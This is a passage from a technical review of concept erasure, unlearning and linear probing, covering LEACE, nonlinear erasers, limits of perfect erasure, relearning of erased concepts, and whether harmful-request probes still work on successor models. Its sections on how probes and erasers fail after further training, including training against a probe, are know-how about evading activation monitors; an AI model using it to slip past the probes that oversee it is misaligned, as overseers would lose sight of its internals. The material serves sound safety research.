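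Under the restriction, each classifier reports one fixed level of confidence, so only the side of the boundary matters. Guarding against such classifiers means limiting their accuracy, which LEACE doesn't do. In the example, suppose the second model answers yes when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, which happens only at (1, 1). If the answer is yes, $b$ is certainly +1, and if it is no, there is a one-in-three chance that $b = +1$. The answer provides about 0.31 bits of information about a one-bit concept.

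With more than two classes, the protection can fail entirely, as it did for the four clusters when a classifier predicted the quadrant. Ravfogel and colleagues extended this result to any data that a set of boundaries divides into regions, each containing only one concept value. If the classifier has one class per region, its output can reveal almost the whole bit of information about the concept.

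They tested this on the BERT biographies after erasing gender with R-LACE. For 15 pairs of professions, ordinary classifiers that told the two professions apart leaked little about gender. They then trained classifiers with 2 to 64 output classes to reveal as much about gender as possible, and four to eight classes were enough to recover it perfectly. Because these classifiers were trained only to reveal gender, the experiment shows what a downstream model could leak, and an ordinary profession classifier might leak much less. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, which is far more classes than this recovery needed.

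### Erasers for nonlinear readers

A kernel method fits a linear model to a long list of nonlinear features of the activation. For a polynomial kernel of degree 2, the list includes the product of every pair of entries, so it would expose $b$ in the example. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel et al.) runs the R-LACE game on such features to find the direction to remove, then trains a network to produce edited activations whose features lack that direction.

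On GloVe word vectors, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy before erasure. After erasure, accuracy fell to between 49% and 75% for classifiers that used the same kernel as the eraser. Erasure mostly didn't protect against other classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings averaged 59%, but a polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98%. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser used. Combining several kernels into one eraser didn't help.

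Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain the failure as the same limitation that linear erasure has, but in a different feature space. The method stops readers that are linear in one set of features. Its guarantee does not cover readers that combine those features nonlinearly or compute different ones.

**Density matching.** A more ambitious target is to give the classes the same distribution, not just the same average. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes. This discrepancy is the distance between the classes' average feature vectors under a Gaussian kernel, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In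 the example, a projection onto a single direction would make the distributions identical only if it kept just the first entry or just the second.

Matching the distributions approximately can leave a small gap between the means, which linear readers would detect. The best version of LEOPARD therefore applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first. The table shows that version's results, with MLPs as the readers. For the tweets, the concept is whether the author wrote in African-American or Standard American English, which the dataset uses as a stand-in for race.

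| Data and concept | Dimensions kept | Concept accuracy before | After | Chance | Main-task accuracy before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe words, gender | 125 | 100.0% | 51.8% | 50.0% | – | – |
| BERT biographies, gender | 150 | 99.4% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 80.0% | 65.5% |
| BERT biographies, gender | 50 | 99.4% | 54.1% | 53.5% | 80.0% | 54.1% |
| Tweets, dialect | 15 | 88.0% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 75.8% | 70.2% |

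On the biographies, LEOPARD brings recovery of the concept close to chance, but keeping only 150 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations lowers accuracy at predicting the profession by 14.5 points. R-LACE removed one dimension and lowered that accuracy by 0.2 points, but it stopped only linear probes. Even when LEOPARD kept just 50 dimensions, the MLP beat the majority guess by 0.6 points, which is too large a gap to be sampling noise with about 100,000 test biographies. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that projection is imprecise here. It has to delete a whole dimension even if the concept shows up only in how that dimension combines with others.

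**Nonlinear encoders.** Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a sequence of small networks, each trained to lower the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the edited activation and the concept. HSIC sums the squared covariances between nonlinear features of two variables and, for suitable kernels, is zero only if the variables are independent. Other loss terms train the networks to preserve information about the original activation and, where labels exist, about the main task.

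In Akbari and colleagues' main experiments on BERT, the strongest nonlinear probe scored 8 to 14 points above chance after the best competing erasure method was applied, and close to chance after Obliviator. How much erasing gender lowered accuracy at predicting profession depended on the model, and the drop was only mild with activations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B and profession labels available. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on BERT reflects how that model mixes gender with profession, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world.

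*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures how mixed two concepts are by erasing one with LEACE and recording how much harder the other becomes to read. When Pont and Garth separated the concepts with a learned transformation before applying existing erasers, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage. This suggests that at least part of the accuracy usually lost to erasure is due to how the model arranges its concepts, which can be changed before anything is erased.

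### The limits of perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information an ideal eraser could keep. In its notation, $A$ is the concept, $X$ is the activation and $Z = f(X)$ is the edited activation ($Z$ no longer stands for the label). Erasure is perfect when the mutual information $I(Z;A)$ is zero, or equivalently when $Z$ and $A$ are independent. No method that sees only $Z$, however complex, can then recover any information about $A$.

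An eraser can satisfy this definition by mapping every activation to zero, so it matters whether one can also preserve other information. The paper assumes finitely many possible activations, each belonging to only one class. Perfect erasure is then achievable whenever there are more possible activations than concept values.

An eraser can remove all information about a concept and still preserve some information about the activation. Suppose it outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12 + v(x)$ and 0 otherwise. The output is independent of the concept if $v$ averages zero in every class. This gives one linear equation per concept value, with one unknown $v(x)$ per activation $x$. If there are more unknowns than equations, a nonzero solution exists, and the output then carries some information about the activation.

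The most that can survive follows from the chain rule for mutual information. Because $Z$ depends on $A$ only through $X$,

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X \mid A) = I(Z;X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A),$$

where the second equality uses $I(Z;A) = 0$. The term $H(X \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the activation, in bits, that remains once the concept is known. An eraser reaches the bound if $Z$ and $A$ together determine $X$.

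In the example, the four activations are equally likely and carry 2 bits. Knowing $b$ leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so a perfect eraser can keep at most 1 bit. Keeping only $a$ reaches this bound, as does keeping only $ab$. For any concept with two values, $H(X \mid A)$ is at most one bit below $H(X)$, so the bound requires losing at most one bit. LEOPARD therefore loses 618 dimensions because it uses a projection on these particular activations, not because every perfect eraser must lose that many.

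The paper's own erasers use couplings, which pair activations from different classes so that each pair can share an output. Pairing (1, 1) with (1, −1), and (−1, −1) with (−1, 1), keeps $a$. Pairing (1, 1) with (−1, 1), and (−1, −1) with (1, −1), keeps $ab$. Finding the lowest-entropy coupling is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum.

Constructing a coupling requires knowing the full distribution of activations in each class. This requirement is reasonable for a fixed vocabulary of word vectors, but a language model's activations on new text almost never repeat, so nobody can tabulate their distribution. The construction is therefore more a demonstration of what is possible in principle than a practical tool.

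An eraser that keeps more than $H(X \mid A)$ bits must leak some information about $A$. If it must keep $u$ bits, the smallest achievable leak is between $u - H(X \mid A)$ and $u \cdot I(A;X)/H(X)$ bits. In the example, an eraser that keeps 1.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits about $b$, and the best one leaks at most 0.75 bits.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) aims to reach the bound with ordinary training. An encoder turns $X$ into $Z$, and a decoder reconstructs $X$ from $Z$ and the true concept value $A$. The loss is the reconstruction error plus an HSIC penalty on dependence between $Z$ and $A$. Perfect reconstruction means that $Z$ and $A$ determine $X$, which is the condition for reaching the bound. The paper proves that if $Z$ is also independent of $A$, no other deterministic encoding independent of $A$ keeps more information.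 On the BERT biographies, the method kept more accuracy on professions than Obliviator did at a given level of gender leakage, even when only Obliviator had the profession labels.

The proof assumes that everything in the activation other than the concept is independent of the concept. It also describes an encoder that meets both conditions exactly, and Simai and colleagues state that training on a finite sample may not produce one. As evidence that the trained encoders come close, they again use probes and dependence tests on held-out data.

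An encoder can meet the theorem's conditions exactly and still leave the concept recoverable. For example, the encoding $z = ab$ is independent of the concept $b$, and $z$ and $b$ together determine $a$, and hence the whole activation, so the encoding meets the conditions. But anyone who knows $a$ can multiply it by $z$ to recover $b$. Inside a transformer, a later layer could get $a$ from another token's activation, which the eraser may not have modified.

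Choosing $z = a$ would have avoided the problem here, but no such choice exists when the concept is associated with a task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if an edited activation is independent of the concept but still informative about the label, it must reveal something about the concept to a reader who knows the label. Even if the hospital erased the tube perfectly, the embeddings would still reveal something about it among patients with the same diagnosis, unless they had become useless for the diagnosis.

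### Independence and failed searches

A proof that $I(Z;A) = 0$ shows that no probe can predict $A$ from $Z$ better than chance, whereas a nonlinear probe that scores at chance is evidence only about similar probes. In the kernel experiments, a sigmoid-kernel probe predicted gender with 49% accuracy after every type of erasure. A team that tested only this probe would have concluded that every eraser worked, but an MLP could predict gender from the same vectors with 97% accuracy.

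Small choices in the search for a probe can also change how much is recovered. In the X-ray study, the main analysis used a small validation set to pick either logistic regression or an MLP for each data split. With DINOv2 embeddings, this gave an AUROC of 0.671 for detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, while the MLP alone reached 0.723. With BiomedCLIP embeddings, the figures were 0.648 and 0.731. The best probe found gives a lower limit on what is recoverable, and a better search can only raise that limit.

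A low HSIC estimate doesn't guarantee independence either. The true value is zero only under independence, but researchers have to estimate it from a sample. As Akbari and colleagues point out, a sufficiently jagged function can make two independent variables look dependent in any finite sample, so the test has to be limited to smooth functions. It can therefore miss a code that is more jagged than those functions.

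Anyone can check the condition in *LEACE* by comparing the class averages, but no finite set of activations can confirm perfect erasure without assumptions about how the concept might be hidden.

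## Ordinary further training with no pressure on the concept

Most further training is unrelated to the erased or monitored concept. Developers turn base models into chat models or train them on a stronger model's written reasoning, and users fine-tune open models on their own data. This training still changes the weights that erasers and probes depend on.

### Erasing from activations or from weights

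LEACE and the other methods described so far edit activations without changing the weights, so anyone who has the weights can recover the concept by turning the edit off. Further training can change the direction that encodes the concept, so that an eraser fitted earlier removes the wrong direction. If the edit stays on during training, the model may re-encode the concept in a new direction. In both cases, the weights below the edit never lost the concept, so they don't have to relearn it.

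Other methods change the model's weights until it no longer recognises or produces the concept. Researchers call this unlearning, and for image generators they also call it concept erasure. It suits openly released models, because users could delete an edit to the activations. Unlearning methods rarely come with mathematical guarantees, so researchers usually test them by trying to bring the concept back.

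### Networks with readable weights

In a large model, it is hard to tell whether a concept has left the weights or the model has only stopped expressing it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks small enough to inspect. Each network learns a logical formula such as "($x_1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$) or ($x_5$ and $x_6$ and $x_7$ and $x_8$)". Each bracketed group, called a clause, stands for one concept, and the network should output yes when every variable in at least one clause is true. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer. Some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a clause and push the output towards yes, while others suppress false positives from stray variables.

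The team erased one or two clauses from each network with three standard methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause.
- The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network to do better on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original.
- Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the original's outputs on data that leaves out the clause.

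They tuned each method until the network recognised none of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause but still recognised the other clauses. Then they fine-tuned the erased networks for 60 steps (the paper's tables call them epochs) and recorded the step at which each network again recognised 80% of the inputs satisfying the erased clause. The table gives the median number of steps, with the share of runs that never reached 80% in brackets. The medians evidently cover only the runs that reached 80%.

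| Fine-tuning data | Gradient ascent | Task vector | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erased clause only | 7 (0%) | 10 (0%) | 17 (0%) |
| All clauses | 9 (0%) | 10 (0%) | – (100%) |
| Other clauses only | 37 (54%) | 14 (17%) | – (100%) |
| Other clauses only, some variables shared | 25 (17%) | 6 (0%) | 59 (94%) |

After task-vector erasure, the clause usually came back even though the fine-tuning data never contained it. After gradient ascent, it came back in just under half of all runs, but in most runs where the clauses shared variables. A likely reason is that erasure barely changed the weights that encoded the clause, even though the networks had stopped recognising it. The average cosine distance between the original and erased weights was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and 0.017 after task-vector erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

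The distilled networks had a distance of about 1. That is weak evidence if the comparison goes neuron by neuron, because two networks with different random starts would look unrelated even if they had learned the same clauses. The recovery times are stronger evidence. A distilled network has never trained on the clause, so its 17 steps are roughly what learning a new clause takes, and the other two kinds of network needed about half as many. The 80% criterion ignores false positives, so a network that had only become more likely to answer yes to every input would pass it. The distilled networks make that explanation less likely, because the same fine-tuning almost never made them pass.

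Kodama and colleagues then asked whether fine-tuning reverses the erasure or just shakes the weights until a shallow edit comes loose. For each neuron and clause, let $d_0$ be the change in weights that would restore the original network, and let $d_f$ be the change that fine-tuning actually made. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part perpendicular to it, and computed

$$\text{parallel fraction} = \frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert d_f \rVert}.$$

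Suppose erasure lowered two weights by 0.2 each, so that $d_0 = (0.2, 0.2)$. Fine-tuning that moves them by (0.1, 0.1) has a parallel fraction of 1, and fine-tuning that moves them by (0.1, −0.1) has a fraction of 0.

Across 13 combinations of clause number and size, fine-tuning task-vector networks on the other clauses gave average fractions between 0.96 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, the fraction was 0.98 to 0.99 for weights on the erased clause and 0.77 to 0.99 for weights on the other clauses. Random drift is a poor explanation for these values, because the clauses had four to eight variables and random changes in that many dimensions would average only about 0.3 to 0.4.

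The team concludes that fine-tuning tends to restore the original encoding, perhaps because clauses share features. High scores on this measure are weaker evidence for that than they appear. The measure ignores sign, so weights that moved further away from the original would also score 1. And when clauses have separate variables, all the variables in a clause play the same role, so any training that affects the clause tends to raise or lower its weights together, and two such changes are parallel whatever caused them. Sharing variables between clauses breaks some of this symmetry, but the task-vector fractions still stayed at 0.96 or above, so symmetry may not explain everything.

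### Erased concepts in image generators

Stable Diffusion, an open model that generates images from text, is a more realistic case. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) removed ten kinds of object from it, one at a time, then briefly fine-tuned the model to bring each object back. An image classifier recognised the requested object in 74.9% of the original model's pictures. Erased Stable Diffusion, a method that fine-tunes the model away from the concept, cut this to 0.5%, and two kinds of further fine-tuning raised it to 76.7% and 47.0%. Unified Concept Editing, which edits the attention weights directly, cut it to 11.2%, and the same two procedures raised it to 48.8% and 58.3%.

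Liu and Zhang's fine-tuning targeted the erased object, so their experiment shows how easily a model relearns a concept when someone trains it to, but not what happens when the training has another purpose. One of their procedures trains the model on example pictures, and they had no comparison model that never learned the object, so it is also hard to say how much of the recovery came from what the model had learned before the erasure.

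Erased concepts can return by accident. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes a model that had lost the concept "automobile" and, after fine-tuning, drew cars when asked for an airplane. In *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), Li, Xiong and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion with several methods, then fine-tuned each erased model on four pictures of a dog. When the erasure method was Erased Stable Diffusion, the rate at which prompts produced guns rose from 0.02 to 0.24 under one common fine-tuning method, but only to 0.06 and 0.10 under two others. With Unified Concept Editing, it rose from 0.08 to between 0.10 and 0.14. Every rate is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests about 50 test prompts, so the smallest of these changes may be a single picture.

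Li and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning leaves some attention heads (the units that move information between positions) nearly unchanged, and proposed that an erasure lasts longer if it avoids changing those heads. With their own eraser and without this protection, the rate rose from 0.00 to 0.34 after training on the dog. Protecting the 30 most stable heads held it to 0.06, while protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, held it to 0.04. Protecting the stable heads worked better on a test with prompts written to defeat the erasure, but on ordinary prompts, restricting the edit seems to have mattered more than which heads were protected.

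In the image results, as in the small networks, unrelated training can bring an erased concept back. How much returns depends heavily on the eraser and the fine-tuning method, and in some combinations hardly anything does.

### Reusing a probe on a successor model

After ordinary training, the concept is probably still in the model, but the operator needs the probe's old weights and offset to keep finding it. Tsatsos tested this on probes for harmful requests, using four base models with two successors each. One successor was the base model developer's own chat model. DeepSeek had made the other by distillation, training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

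Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts contain alarming words by design, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", and most have unsafe counterparts with the same words. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt that were not in its training data. The table gives the AUROC of each base model's probe on the base model and, unchanged, on the two successors. The angles show how far the difference of means had turned.

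| Base model | On the base model | On the distilled model | On the chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (35°) | 0.872 (34°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35°) | 0.925 (24°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31°) | 0.926 (17°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (31°) | 0.938 (17°) |

The largest loss on XSTest was 0.011, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts the probes had never seen, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest estimates are noisy enough that the true loss in the two smaller distilled models could be 0.03 or 0.04. Still, none of the eight successors showed a clear drop, which is good evidence that the probes keep working after ordinary further training in these model families.

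The probes that transferred partly detect alarming language, which a successor model presumably still has to represent to process its input. They flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the same benchmark, a classifier given only the prompt's text, as short character sequences, scored 0.640, while the base models' probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. The probe's advantage was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. On XSTest, the text classifier scored 0.728, well below every probe. A probe for something less visible in the text, such as deception, might not transfer as well.

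The threshold transferred less well than the ranking. At the same default threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts on the distilled models. Since the AUROC had hardly changed, the scores must have shifted upwards for both harmful and benign prompts. An operator who reused the probe without checking the threshold would have had many more false alarms.

Tsatsos also looked at checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The checkpoints' activations were almost identical to the base models', so the results couldn't show whether a probe still works after activations change. Other reinforcement learning might change activations more, especially if the reward involves the probe.

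### Why the direction can turn while the probe still works

Suppose a probe reads only the first entry of the activation, so its weights are $w = (1, 0)$, and the difference of means is $\delta = (1, 0)$. The gap between the average scores of the two classes is $w \cdot \delta = 1$. Further training then moves the difference of means to (1, 1.73). Its direction has turned by 60 degrees, but the gap is

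$$w \cdot \delta' = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 1.73 = 1,$$

the same as before. The concept now also affects the second entry, and the probe ignores that entry.

The angle is misleading here because the difference of means has also grown, from length 1 to length 2. If it had turned by 60 degrees and kept its length, the gap along the old probe would have fallen to 0.5. If both classes form Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the old probe has an AUROC of 0.92 both before and after the change. The best probe for the new model, which lies along the new difference of means, would reach 0.998 because the separation in that direction is twice as large.

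The same change would stop an old eraser from working. LEACE fitted before the training would leave a difference of means of (0, 1.73), which a new linear probe could detect with an AUROC of 0.99.

If the activations form round clouds and rotation is the only cause of lost separation, a reused probe would keep a fraction of its separation equal to the cosine of the rotation angle. For the distilled models that Tsatsos studied, that fraction would be 82% to 86%. The reused probes kept 88% to 98% of what a new probe achieved, which suggests that some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes. This evidence is tentative because it comes from four models with wide error bars, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

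In a high-dimensional space, a random drift is likely to have little effect on a probe, even if it rotates the concept's direction substantially. In Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, such a drift would typically have only 1/64 of its length along the probe's weights. If it were 0.7 times as long as the difference of means, it would rotate that difference by about 35 degrees but change the probe's gap by only around 1% of the difference's length. Real drift isn't random, but ordinary training doesn't specifically push it along the probe's weights. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them about as much as the safety direction. Training against a probe is different because the gradient can produce drift along the probe's weights.

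### The filter can fail when the direction hasn't moved

The weights that best detect a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept shifts the activations, as the example of request length showed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) drew this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They call the direction an activation pattern, because it shows where a signal appears, and the weights an extraction filter, because they must pick out the signal and cancel everything else. For two classes with the same covariance, the best linear filter is parallel to the regression weights $\Sigma^{-1}c$ in LEACE's formula. Fel and colleagues note that the filter and the difference of means generally point the same way only when the activations vary equally in all directions.

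In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, only one of two measurements has a different average in each class, yet the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the other, solely to cancel correlated noise. A probe that relies on such cancellation is fragile. In another of their examples, the first measurement contains the signal plus a strong distraction, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second contains only the distraction, $x_2 = d$. The filter (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Let $s$ be +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and let $d$ be Gaussian noise unrelated to harmfulness, with mean zero and standard deviation 20. A probe that uses this filter has an AUROC of 1.0.

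Now suppose that further training shrinks the second entry by a fifth, so that $x_2 = 0.8d$. The difference of means is still (2, 0), so its direction hasn't turned at all. But the probe's score is now

$$x_1 - x_2 = s + 0.2d.$$

The leftover distraction has a standard deviation of 4, twice the gap of 2 between the classes, so the AUROC falls to 0.64. The concept is still perfectly readable, since new weights of (1, −1.25) would cancel the distraction again. If $d$ had a nonzero mean, the change would also shift every score by the same amount, and the old threshold would be in the wrong place. Comparing the difference of means before and after training would reveal neither failure.

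Some probes fail to transfer. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examined models adapted by tuning the prompt or a learned prefix. A probe fitted under the original prompt had an F1 score (a measure of how well predicted labels match the true ones) of 0.77 to 0.83 under that prompt, but only 0.16 to 0.73 under the adapted ones. Padding the original prompt to the same length caused a similar drop, so the drop may not reflect anything specific the model learned. F1 also depends on the threshold used to assign labels, so a shift in the probe's outputs may account for some of the drop.

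How well a probe works after further training also depends on which token's activations it reads. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fitted probes on six base models to tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, then applied them to the post-trained versions. Separation was measured as $d'$, the distance between the average scores of the two classes divided by their spread. With Gaussian scores, a $d'$ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. On the tokens of the text itself, reused probes lost at most 0.15 on average compared with newly fitted ones. At the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Many probes on the text tokens had the maximum measurable score, which could have hidden small losses. On the short chat messages, most probes scored below that maximum, and the largest loss was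 still only 0.16.

Refitting didn't always restore the probe's performance at the last token. In four of the six model families, even a new probe did worse there on at least one set of texts after post-training, with $d'$ falling by 0.38 to 0.90. Nobody had trained these models to hide who wrote a text. Some of the linearly readable information at that position was gone, although it was still available a few tokens earlier.

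This limits how far the good results on successor models apply to a deployed monitor. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the bare prompt and ran the chat models without their chat format. A deployed monitor might instead read the tokens that a chat format inserts between the request and the answer, which is closer to where Laubrock's probes lost the most. An operator would need to test a probe on labelled examples at the same position and in the same format before reusing it there.

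## How a model rebuilds a concept in a new direction

Ordinary further training changes a concept's direction largely as a side effect. But when an erasure stays in place and the concept is still useful for the task, training favors moving the concept to a new direction. Fel and colleagues worked out how this happens in a linear network small enough to analyze by hand, then looked for the same pattern in larger models.

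### The gradient under an erasure

The network's input $x$ has two parts: core features $x_c$, which the network is supposed to use, and one unwanted feature $x_u$. An encoder, the matrix $W$, turns the input into a hidden activation $Wx$. The erasure multiplies this activation by a fixed projection $P$, which sets its component along the concept's direction to zero. An output layer with weights $w$ then makes the prediction

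$$\hat{y} = w^\top P\, W x.$$

Let $\delta$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For half the squared error, $\delta$ is the prediction minus the target. By the chain rule, a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(Pw)\,E[\delta x]^\top, \qquad \Delta w = -\eta\,P W\,E[\delta x].$$

Both changes are outputs of $P$, so neither has a component along the erased direction. The old encoding of $x_u$ and the output weight that used to read it therefore stay the same, apart from any weight decay.

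The unwanted feature enters the hidden activation through its own column of $W$, which changes by

$$\Delta W_u = -\eta\,(Pw)\,E[\delta x_u].$$

The vector $Pw$ is the part of the output weights that remains after the erasure, so it is the direction the output layer already uses to read the core features. The new encoding of $x_u$ grows along this direction.

The column also starts growing at the first training step after erasure. In a well-trained linear model, the error $\delta$ is uncorrelated with $x_u$, because training would have used any correlation to reduce the error. If the model gave $x_u$ a coefficient of $\beta$, exact erasure removes $\beta x_u$ from the prediction. When $x_u$ has variance one and is independent of the core features, $E[\delta x_u]$ changes from zero to $-\beta$, and the first step adds $\eta\beta\,Pw$ to the column.

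Even a perfect eraser doesn't prevent the model from rebuilding the concept. The growth is not proportional to what remains of the encoding, because $W_u$ does not appear on the right-hand side of its own equation. An eraser that leaves some of the encoding behind lets the rebuild start further along but hardly changes its speed.

### One step by hand

Suppose the target is $x_c + x_u$, where $x_c$ and $x_u$ are independent scalar features with mean zero and variance one. The encoder is the identity, so the hidden activation is $(x_c, x_u)$. With output weights (1, 1), the model predicts the target exactly.

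Now erase the second hidden coordinate. The output layer receives $(x_c, 0)$ and predicts $x_c$, so the error is $-x_u$. Its average product with $x_c$ is 0 and with $x_u$ is −1. The surviving output weights are $Pw = (1, 0)$. A step of size 0.1 therefore changes the encoder by

$$\Delta W = -0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

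The first hidden coordinate is now $x_c + 0.1x_u$. The second is unchanged at $x_u$, which the erasure still removes. The output weights don't change on this first step.

The table shows how the example changes until training converges. For the last column, $x_u$ is either +1 or −1, $x_c$ is Gaussian, and a new linear probe predicts $x_u$ from the output layer's input.

| Steps | First hidden coordinate | Prediction | AUROC of a refitted probe |
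| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $x_c$ | $x_c$ | 0.50 |
| 1 | $x_c + 0.10x_u$ | $x_c + 0.10x_u$ | 0.56 |
| 2 | $x_c + 0.19x_u$ | $1.01x_c + 0.19x_u$ | 0.61 |
| 10 | $0.95x_c + 0.65x_u$ | $1.08x_c + 0.73x_u$ | 0.83 |
| Convergence | $0.85x_c + 0.85x_u$ | $x_c + x_u$ | 0.92 |

At convergence, the network uses $x_u$ as fully as it did before, with the erasure still in place. A probe applied to the second coordinate after the erasure receives only zeros, so its AUROC stays at 0.5 throughout.

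The old encoding also still exists upstream of the erasure, and its output weight is still 1. Switching the erasure off at the end would change the prediction to $x_c + 2x_u$, so the model would rely on the concept twice as heavily as it did at the start.

Erasing the concept a second time would do more damage than the first. The first erasure removed a coordinate that contained only $x_u$. By the end, the remaining coordinate contains $x_c$ and $x_u$ in equal parts, so removing it would also remove the core feature and leave the model with neither feature. Larger networks have more room to separate the two, but the new encoding still starts along a direction that the core features occupy.

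### Stopping before the rebuild finishes

Rebuilding takes time, so some of the erasure's effect can remain after a short training run. How much remains depends on how well the core features can replace the unwanted feature $x_u$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $x_u$ and the combination of core features that best predicts it. After the erasure, training can recover the lost performance by rebuilding $x_u$ or by putting more weight on that combination. At first it does both, and later it moves the extra weight back to $x_u$.

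Fel and colleagues solved a simplified version in which both kinds of weight learn at the same rate $\mu$. By time $t$, the share of the original reliance on $x_u$ that has returned is

$$1 - \tfrac12\left(e^{-\mu(1+\rho)t} + e^{-\mu(1-\rho)t}\right).$$

When $\rho$ is close to 1, the first exponential decays quickly and the second very slowly, so reliance stays near one half for a long time. If $\rho = 0.95$ and training stops when the extra weight on the core features peaks, the model has removed 98% of the excess loss caused by the erasure but regained only 53% of its reliance on $x_u$. For a concept unrelated to the core features, it would have regained 86% at the same loss. With $\rho = 0.5$, the model regains 62% of its reliance by the peak, compared with 67% for an unrelated concept at the same loss, so stopping early gains little.

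This makes erasure better suited to short fine-tuning runs than to pretraining. Even in the favourable case, about half of the model's reliance on the erased concept returns.

### Every earlier layer gets the same signal

The same rebuilding signal appears in networks with a residual stream. If the erasure acts after block $j$, the gradient passes back through $P$ and then reaches every earlier block directly, because the stream carries it down unchanged. Let $g_i$ be the vector that block $i$ multiplies by its output matrix. If the layers above the erasure are approximately linear, with combined weights $w$, this direct route contributes

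$$-\eta\,(Pw)\,E[\delta g_i]^\top$$

to the change in that matrix. This is the two-layer result with $g_i$ in place of the input. Every block below the erasure whose $g_i$ contains the concept therefore gets a push to write it along $Pw$.

The freezing result mostly no longer holds, because only the output matrix of the last block before the erasure keeps its component along the erased direction unchanged. Earlier blocks can change what they write along that direction, since later blocks may read it and pass the information on in another direction before the erasure. Blocks after the erasure can also write the concept back along the original direction.

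Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with six core features, 32-dimensional activations, and one nonlinear block on each side of the erasure. They trained it for 10,000 steps without an erasure, then another 6,000 with a fixed erasure. The best possible accuracy on the task was 79.2% with the unwanted feature and 60.8% without it. Within 100 steps of the erasure, a linear probe explained all the variance in the unwanted feature ($R^2 = 1.00$), and the network had returned to the best possible accuracy.

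A fresh erasure fitted during the first 1,000 steps cut accuracy to between 42% and 56%, lower than that of a model that never had the unwanted feature. This drop fits the theory, because the new encoding shares its direction with part of the core. Over the last 2,000 steps, a fresh erasure left accuracy at 57% to 60%, so the overlap between the new encoding and the core had slowly shrunk.

The choice of direction mattered from the beginning. When the team projected out the direction of a least-squares probe instead of the direction in which the feature shifts the activations, the feature stayed perfectly readable and accuracy didn't fall, so the network had nothing to rebuild.

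Erasing the concept at every layer would close some of these routes, but it does not stop a model from building a new one. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) uses this rebuilding to make a language model's refusals more robust. Each round of training finds a direction that refusal of harmful requests depends on and erases it, along with all the directions from earlier rounds, at every layer and token. The model is then trained to refuse anyway. The trained models had several refusal directions that worked independently. The pressure to rebuild was about as strong as it can be, because the models were trained directly on the behaviour that the erasure had disabled.

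### Birds and backgrounds

The Waterbirds experiment tests for re-encoding in DINOv2, the image model in which LEACE left the background readable by a nonlinear probe. All 2,066 land and water birds in the training set had matching backgrounds, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test set showed 256 other birds on both backgrounds. Fel and colleagues report that ordinary training reached 51.6% worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, that the model classifies worst.

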